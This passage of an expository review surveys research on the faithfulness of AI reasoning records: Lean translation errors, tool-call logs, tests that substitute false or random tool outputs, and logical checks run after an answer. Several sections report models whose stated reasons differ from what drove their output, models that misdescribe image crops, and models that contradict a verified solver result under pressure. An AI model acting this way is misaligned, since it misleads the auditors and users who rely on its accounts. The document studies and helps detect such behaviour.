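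DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premise and the conclusion as the same sentence, and noted in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Most people would understand the English in much the same way, but the step from Tokyo to the Olympics is the only inference in the problem. DeepSeek-R1 made that inference while translating the problem into Lean, so the proof only repeats the result. A benchmark that scores answers marks DeepSeek-R1 right and GPT-5 wrong.

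The judge missed DeepSeek-R1's substitution and another in a different problem, where the same model turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six missed errors, as well as false alarms about logically equivalent translations.

Missed errors matter most when the answer was correct. A fabricated axiom that leads to the correct label causes no prediction error, and in the one-pass baseline condition nothing else would reveal it. Kim and colleagues sampled correct answers but acknowledge that they may have missed unfaithful ones. Successful gaming would mostly occur among correct answers, so this limitation weakens their finding of no systematic gaming. The finding also comes from two models that newer ones have since replaced.

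### Proving a claim and its negation

Other studies from 2026 use Lean itself to test translations. For *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and had GPT-5.2 alter each slightly to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean. A separate prover then tried to prove each translation and its negation. Proving the negation means finding values that satisfy the premises but not the conclusion.

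A faithful translation of a step should be provable if the step is true and refutable if it is false. If the prover proves the translation of a false step, the translator has repaired the error without flagging it, which Cornish and colleagues call *silent correction*. In their example, a false step involves the equation $3^x=5$. The translator Kimina declared $x$ to be a natural number, though it had correctly used real numbers for the true version. No natural number satisfies the equation, so any conclusion follows from it.

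All four specialised translators often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the best of them at translating true steps, had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training on provable statements teaches a translator to make statements provable. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 did better. For anyone who uses Lean to check a chain of thought, silent correction is the worst kind of error, because it lets false steps pass the check.

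This test can prove that a translator is unfaithful but not that it is faithful, because a translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every true step and "0 = 1" for every false one would get a perfect score. Proving a negation can also expose a single faulty problem, as when the system in *Ax-Prover* (2025) refuted a faulty machine-translated theorem about four primes.

### Two answers to a problem that has one

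Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, apply a similar idea to problems that ask for a value. They leave a blank for the answer in the Lean statement and have a prover try several candidates. If the problem has only one answer and Lean accepts proofs for two different ones, the Lean statement must be wrong.

For example, in one problem some children share 12 candies, each child gets 4, and the task is to find the number of children. One translator kept only the condition that the answer divides 12, so Lean accepted both 3 and 6. Another problem defines a new operation $\otimes$ and concerns a number $z$ with $z\otimes z=z^2+40$. The translator used ordinary multiplication, which reduces the condition to $0=40$, so Lean accepted both 0 and 25.

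Lin and colleagues report three rates of unfaithful statements, which measure different things.

| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 5.4% | Statements by three open-weight translators that the main experiment flagged |
| 6.1% | The same translators' statements that any run flagged, including later variations of the experiment |
| 1.8% | Problems, 11 of 626, with at least one flagged statement by GPT-5.6 Sol |

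All three figures are lower bounds on the number of wrong translations. In the main experiment, Lean accepted an answer for only 46 percent of the statements, and the rest could not be flagged. About 12 percent of the statements with an accepted answer were flagged. A wrong statement that allows only one answer also goes unnoticed. DeepSeek-R1's version of the medal problem is an example, since it proves one answer and not its opposite.

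Two language models also judged the 225 statements behind the 6.1 percent. Both called 187 of them unfaithful and 17 faithful. Both reversed their verdict on all 17 when told that Lean had accepted two values. The second prompt nearly revealed the answer, so the reversal adds little. But the two accepted values had already shown that these statements were wrong, so the first round usefully measures what judges overlook.

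### Empty statements and strict judges

Some translations into Lean are wrong because they are trivially true. *Sage* (2026) describes a yes-or-no question written as "P or not P", which Lean can prove in one step without answering the question. In *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote theorems whose conclusion was `True`, and GPT-5 wrote theorems stating only that some object exists, with no conditions on it.

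Other errors come from Lean's conventions. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain that dividing by zero gives zero in Lean, as does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. Their automatic checks of five well-known benchmarks and their variants found 398 machine-certifiable defects, including theorems with counterexamples or contradictory premises.

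*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) tests for contradictory premises by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion. The test should catch many cases where GPT-5 added a contradictory axiom. It would not catch the three-line file about Rex, because `h` proves only that Rex barks.

The paper combines this test with numerical checks and language-model judges. On its own set of statements about special functions, 4.8 percent of the translations that passed were wrong, compared with 15.7 percent when GPT-5.5 judged alone. But the combined method also flagged 45 percent of the correct translations, compared with 18 percent for GPT-5.5 alone.

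*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compilation rates overstate the quality of translations into Lean. Eight systems translated 227 university-level statements, and a translation passed if it compiled and two judge models both rated it at least 9 out of 10. Compilation rates exceeded pass rates by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The gap was largest for an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could revise its work using Lean's error messages, and human reviewers confirmed 23.8 of its 29.5 points as real errors. Access to Lean's feedback raised the agent's compilation rate by 49.3 points on average, but 22.1 of those points were translations that failed the judges.

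One of the agent's errors concerned a set of matrices closed under products and inverses, which should contain the identity matrix. Lean's main library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The agent's version of the theorem is therefore false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but lacks the identity.

Newer models make far fewer errors. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled 94 and 96 percent of the statements in a single attempt, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83 percent for each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejections and found only 4 real translation errors. This partly follows from arithmetic. If a share $e$ of the compiled translations is wrong, and the judge accepts a share $m$ of the wrong ones and rejects a share $f$ of the right ones, then the share of rejections that are real errors is

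$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}$$

If $m$ and $f$ are both 10 percent, the share of rejections that are real errors is 79 percent when 30 percent of the translations are wrong, but only 8 percent when 1 percent are wrong. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from the two newer models, so those models' true error rate could be higher than an estimate based on the rejections.

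## Tool calls and checks made after the answer

Lean checks a proof that a language model has already written. Many systems also let the model call tools such as a calculator, a code interpreter or an image cropper while it works, and some run a logical check after it answers. These systems can leave three records of how they reached a decision.

Suppose the bank replaces its network with a language model that can call a calculator. An applicant repays 1,150 euros a month out of an income of 2,500. The surrounding software logs that the model sent `1150 / 2500` to the calculator and received 0.46. The model then writes that it calculated the debt ratio and declined the loan because the ratio exceeds 40 percent. A rule checker compares the decision with the bank's policy and finds that a refusal is correct at 46 percent. Although all three records agree, the model may still have declined the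 loan because of the applicant's address.

### What a log can prove

Ordinary software writes the log of tool calls, so the log is good evidence of which calls ran and what they returned. It can also rule out a call's influence on the answer if the call never ran or returned its value after the answer. But the log doesn't show that the model used a value it received.

The arguments in the log are useful too. When Somov and colleagues had a tool compute the chemistry grade from a checklist, most of the gap between checklist and grade disappeared, but a gap of 26 points remained for Gemma-2 2B, the smallest model they discuss in that test. It often failed to pass the edited checklist to the tool correctly. Anyone can find this error without an experiment by comparing the checklist with the logged arguments.

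The model's account is only text, so a reader has to check it against the log. If it mentions a call that is missing from the log, it is wrong. Even an account that matches the log may leave out what drove the output.

### Replacing a returned value

An experimenter can test whether the calculator's result affected the decision by keeping the application fixed, replacing 0.46 with 0.30, and letting the model continue.

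| What the model does after receiving 0.30 | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Approves the loan | The decision depended on the returned value |
| Declines and cites 46 percent | The model worked out the ratio itself, or decided on other grounds |
| Declines and cites 30 percent | The decision did not depend on the value, and the stated reason no longer supports it |
| Repeats the call or reports a fault | The model read the value, but the test doesn't show what the original decision rested on |

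The test measures how much a model depends on its calculator, not how reliable the model is. A good system should depend on its calculator without accepting every value it returns, so a model that rejects a false value may be working well.

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with a broken calculator. They generated 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and put a false result in the prompt as the calculator's output. For a problem whose answer was 25, the prompt might contain 21, 205 or −25. Accuracy fell by up to 47 percent below the models' best without a tool. The models tended to copy the false number and make up a justification for it.

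In this condition the tool returned only false values, so a correct answer means the model rejected the tool's value. The table shows how often the models did so when they reasoned before answering, with and without a warning that the tool can make mistakes.

| Model | Correct, no warning | Correct, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% |
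| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 93% | 95% |

The false value determined at most 54 percent of GPT-3.5's answers without the warning and 19 percent with it. These are upper limits because some wrong answers may have been the model's own mistakes. One line in the prompt can therefore greatly change how much a model depends on a tool. These models are old, though, and they didn't decide to make the calls themselves.

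### Taking the tool away

A cruder test is to remove the tool. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) compared seven models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition math problems, chosen because code is useful for them but can't supply the whole solution.

With the interpreter, average accuracy rose from 37.8 to 43.3 percent. The largest gain was for o4-mini, from 45.1 to 64.4 percent, while GPT-4.1-mini got slightly worse. The written solutions, however, got a little worse. Among solutions with correct answers, those written with the interpreter lacked 48.8 percent of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 46.2 percent for those written without it. GPT-5, as judge, rated the solutions without the interpreter better in 52.4 percent of comparisons, although for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 it rated those with the interpreter better.

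In one example, a model asked to find a minimum derives it step by step when it has no interpreter. With the interpreter, it runs repeated numerical searches and arrives at the correct value without proving that nothing smaller exists. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this *tool-induced myopia*. They found evidence of it in about 55 percent of the solutions they read from those they had scored as high-risk.

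The solution with the searches may more accurately show what produced the answer, even though it is worse mathematics. If a numerical search produced the answer, a solution that reports the search is faithful, while an elegant derivation added afterwards would not be. The study's scores measure the quality of the written argument, so they don't show whether it reflects how the answer was found.

Removing the interpreter also removes any benefit the model gets from planning and writing the code. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues never replaced a returned value with a false one, so the rise in accuracy shows that access to the tool helped, but not how much of that help came from the values it returned.

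### Random crops in place of the right ones

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* tests both changes on six models that can crop and enlarge parts of a photograph. In one condition, the models answered without the tool. In another, they could call it, but every call returned a random part of the photograph. The table gives accuracy on V\*, the set of questions about small objects.

| Model | Normal | No tool | Random crops | Runs with random crops that reached the call limit |
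|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8% | 81.2% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 82.0% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 84.2% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 82.3% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes is as accurate with random crops as with its own, so its accuracy on these questions doesn't depend on what the crops contain. Mini-o3's accuracy drops by 64 points with random crops, even though it could answer 82.3 percent of the questions with no crop at all. Mini-o3 and the Qwen models often wrote in their reasoning that the crop didn't match the request, and they kept requesting new ones until they ran out of calls. Forcing an answer at that point restored only part of the lost accuracy. Mini-o3 therefore does use the content of its crops, but far fewer of its normal answers needed a crop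 than the 64-point drop suggests.

A finer test avoids this chain reaction. The researchers froze a run just after a tool call, inserted either the real crop or a random one, and measured how strongly the model favoured the correct option:

$$g = P(\text{correct option}) - P(\text{strongest wrong option})$$

The contribution of the crop's content is $g_{\text{real}}-g_{\text{random}}$, which averaged 0.053 for DeepEyes, 0.063 for Mini-o3 and 0.198 for Qwen3-VL-8B. In DeepEyes, the real crop raised $g$ by 0.412 over its value before the call, and a random crop raised it by 0.359. About 87 percent of the apparent benefit would therefore have occurred without the real crop's content.

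The study also sorted whole runs. In 73 percent of DeepEyes's runs and 35 percent of Mini-o3's, either the model strongly favoured the correct option before its first call or none of its crops made a noticeable difference. Across the models, in about 58 percent of such runs, the model had already committed to its final answer in the reasoning before the call. The log of such a run lists real calls with real results, so a reader would naturally assume the answer was based on them. This finer test needs the model's probabilities for each option, so outsiders can't run it on closed models that don't release them.

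### Accounts that contradict the picture

A model that ignores its crops may still describe them. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* tests these descriptions on V\* by replacing the first crop with a crop centred on the object in question or a random crop without it. It then checks whether the model's next statement fits the new crop.

| Model | Reports the object when it is absent | Denies the object when it is present |
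|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI (the study's own model) | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes accepts nearly every bad crop as good, and CodeV rejects most good ones. CodeV's result is more surprising because its training rewarded crops that show the right object. The crop test that Hou and colleagues used doesn't check what the model writes, so a model can pass it while writing that the object isn't there.

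When the researchers repeated DeepEyes's training to see how the habit develops, its accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent, and the share of random crops in which it reported the object rose from 51.7 to 100 percent. They suspect that training rewards correct answers to questions that don't require zooming, so the model never has to read the crop. Their own model, trained on questions that it answered better with the right crop than without it, had low error rates, which fits this explanation. These figures concern what a model writes about a crop, but a model could describe every crop correctly and still base its answer on the full photograph.

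### Errors in restating a result

Sometimes the tool's result is the answer and the model only has to put it into words. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) tested this step by giving five small open models a verified yes-or-no result from a solver. Under neutral instructions, four models always reported the result correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. When the prompt pressed for a different answer, Llama contradicted the verified result 62 percent of the time and Qwen 2.5 14B did so 23 percent.

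When a model reverses a solver's result, the error is easy to miss because solver results can be counterintuitive. To prove a property, a solver usually searches for a counterexample. "Unsatisfiable" means that none exists, so the property holds. A model can quote "unsatisfiable" correctly and then conclude that the property fails. Software that checks only the quotation would miss this error.

Huang and Deng prove that a monitor can catch every reversal without false alarms only if it compares the final conclusion with the solver's result. To do this, the monitor must already be able to work out the right conclusion from the result. They therefore recommend that the system print that conclusion directly and leave the model out of this step.

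### Explanations rendered from executed steps

The same idea can apply to the whole explanation. *Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) presents a system for mathematics problems in which the language model only transcribes. The system has 5,741 routes, each written for one form of problem. A text pattern selects the route, and if the route needs the model, the model rewrites the problem in a fixed format. Ordinary algebra software then computes the answer and lists its steps, and a separate component turns the list into prose. This component has no access to the problem and contains no language model, so it can't make up a step.

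One problem is to count the ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of three particular people are neighbours. The model writes only `n=7 k=3`. The software counts $(4-1)!=6$ ways to seat the other four people, which creates four gaps, and $4\times3\times2=24$ ways to place the three people in different gaps. The answer is $6\times24=144$, and the explanation consists of these steps.

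Of the 5,000 MATH test problems, Moxia answered 4,780 correctly and declined the other 220. But Bruno designed routes from those same problems, so the result shows how much of MATH the routes cover, not how Moxia would do on new kinds of problems. The table shows results for other collections, where Moxia mostly had to use its two general routes for word problems.

| Collection | Problems | Answered | Correct among answered |
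|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 4,780 | 100% |
| SVAMP | 300 | 277 | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,100 | 84.5% |
| GSM-HARD | 1,319 | 921 | 68.4% |

If the model misreads a word problem and writes down the wrong equations, Moxia solves them "faithfully and wrongly", as Bruno puts it.

Before each release, an automatic test checks Moxia for a problem seen in solver programs, where the answer is already written into the code. The test changes the numbers in the problem statement and requires the answer to change accordingly. It applies the direct test from the calculator example to every route.

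The claim that the explanation can't depart from the calculation deserves some caution. For seven correct answers, the route computed the answer but its derivation "declined" the problem, and the page lists no explanation for them. This suggests that in at least some routes, the code that lists the steps is separate from the code that computes the answer, and someone has to keep the two consistent. Moxia also produces Lean theorems for many answers, and the first full check found two false theorems accompanying correct answers. Bruno fixed these and published the answers, explanations and theorems, but not the software that produced them. Outsiders can therefore check whether a derivation is valid, but not whether the software used it to compute the answer.

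### A rule check beside a black box

Few tasks are narrow enough for this approach, so a common alternative is to let a neural network decide and have a rule system justify the decision. Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019) criticized a design of this kind in *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*. In that design, a network recognizes features in an image and also gives the final answer. A separate reasoner then builds an explanation from the features, the answer and a knowledge base written by people. Because nothing connects the knowledge base to the way the network computed the answer, the explanation describes what the network should have learned rather than what it did learn.

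The argument applies to any check whose result is a function $c(q,a)$ of only the question $q$ and the answer $a$. If two systems give the same answer to the same question, the check gives the same result for both, even if they reached the answer in different ways. At the bank, the policy checker approves the refusal at 46 percent whether the model used the ratio or the address.

Such a check is still useful for finding errors. Bennetot and colleagues note that if the knowledge base is right, a conflict with it means the network made a mistake. A check can also become part of what causes the output if the system uses it to block answers or request new ones. The check then helps explain why the user received this answer instead of an earlier one, but not why the model proposed it.

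They considered letting the reasoner give the final answer from the features. That would explain the conclusion but not why the network detected those features, and it would waste some of the network's ability. They preferred to extract the knowledge base from the network and use it to guide a second network. This was only a proposal in 2019, and extracted rules need to be tested separately, as the knowledge-graph models show.

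### Logical checks on answers and reasoning steps

Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models, includes automated reasoning checks that can be run on a model's answers. The checks turn a customer's written policy into logical rules, translate each answer into the same logic, and test whether the two agree. A positive result means that the translated answer is consistent with the translated policy. It doesn't guarantee that either translation is accurate, or show whether the model used the policy to produce its answer.

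Other methods check the reasoning as well as the answer. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, translate each step of a chain of thought into logic and check whether it follows from stated premises. In the worked example in *VeriCoT*, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The method labels each premise with its source:

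| Premise | Source |
|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with Bob | Question |
| A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Supplied rules |
| A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |

Charlie is at most 18, so he qualifies. The labels expose assumptions that neither the question nor the rules contain, so a person can reject a bad one before accepting the conclusion. But the solver would accept the same steps from a model that had guessed "yes" and written the argument afterwards. An experimenter could test for that by changing the birth year to 2000, which makes Charlie at least 22, and seeing whether the model's answer changes to "no".

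Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-CoT*, add a test of this type to the logical check. Their method translates the supplied facts and each reasoning step into logic. It then uses *counterfactual attribution*, which estimates how the step would have differed without particular facts, to find out which facts the model relied on. Finally, a solver and a language-model judge assess the step together. Each step gets three scores:

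| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | Whether all the supplied facts together support the step |
| Validity | Whether the facts that the model relied on support the step |
| Utility | Whether the step helps to reach the final answer |

An ordinary rule check doesn't compare groundedness with validity. Suppose the bank's model writes "this applicant has a poor repayment record" and the file contains missed payments. The step is grounded, but if attribution shows that the model wrote it because of the address, it fails on validity, since an address doesn't support a claim about payments.

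Pramanik and colleagues report that NSF-CoT consistently outperformed causal mediation, perturbation probes and behavioural monitoring on OpenBookQA, QASC and HotpotQA. It also identified steps that harmed the final decision. The method is an advance on checking $q$ and $a$ alone, but its result is an estimate. The attribution can miss a fact, particularly when either of two facts would be enough to support a step, and the language-model judge has no formal guarantee. NSF-CoT also attributes steps to the supplied facts, so a step that the model wrote from memory needs separate treatment.

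### What auditors would need from each record

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) discusses such records in pharmaceutical quality control, where staff investigate faults such as a contaminated raw material. The rules there require a complete, tamper-proof audit trail and forbid whoever investigates a fault from approving the corrective action.

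Rombach and colleagues want the formal process model to determine which step comes next and the language model only to carry it out. When the process reaches "classify severity", for example, the language model can answer only "minor", "major" or "critical", and "critical" triggers a notice to the regulator. This prevents skipped approvals and steps in the wrong order, but the language model can still classify a critical fault as minor, because that answer has the right format. Rombach and colleagues conclude that checks made afterwards can catch such errors but aren't guaranteed to.

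Their paper also cites the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026.

For an auditor of the bank's loan decisions, the needs differ by record.

| Record | What the auditor needs | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
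| Log of calls | Every call with its arguments, result, time and tool version, including failed calls, stored where the model can't change it | Whether the model used the results |
| Model's own account | A link from each claim about a tool to the matching log entry | Whether the account omits a cause |
| Rule check | The version of the policy, both translations into logic, and every assumption from outside the file | Why the model proposed the decision |

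The log must also contain the full input, because an auditor can't check whether an address influenced the decision without knowing that the model received it. Under the principle of separation of duties, the model that made a decision probably shouldn't also translate it for the check, since it could repeat its own misreading.

The auditor has to rerun the case to fill in the last column. The bank would need to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and the values that the tools returned. The auditor could then submit the same file many times with the original address and many times with one from another district, since a language model may answer differently from one run to the next. If the refusal rate changes, the address matters, even if all three records cite only the debt ratio.
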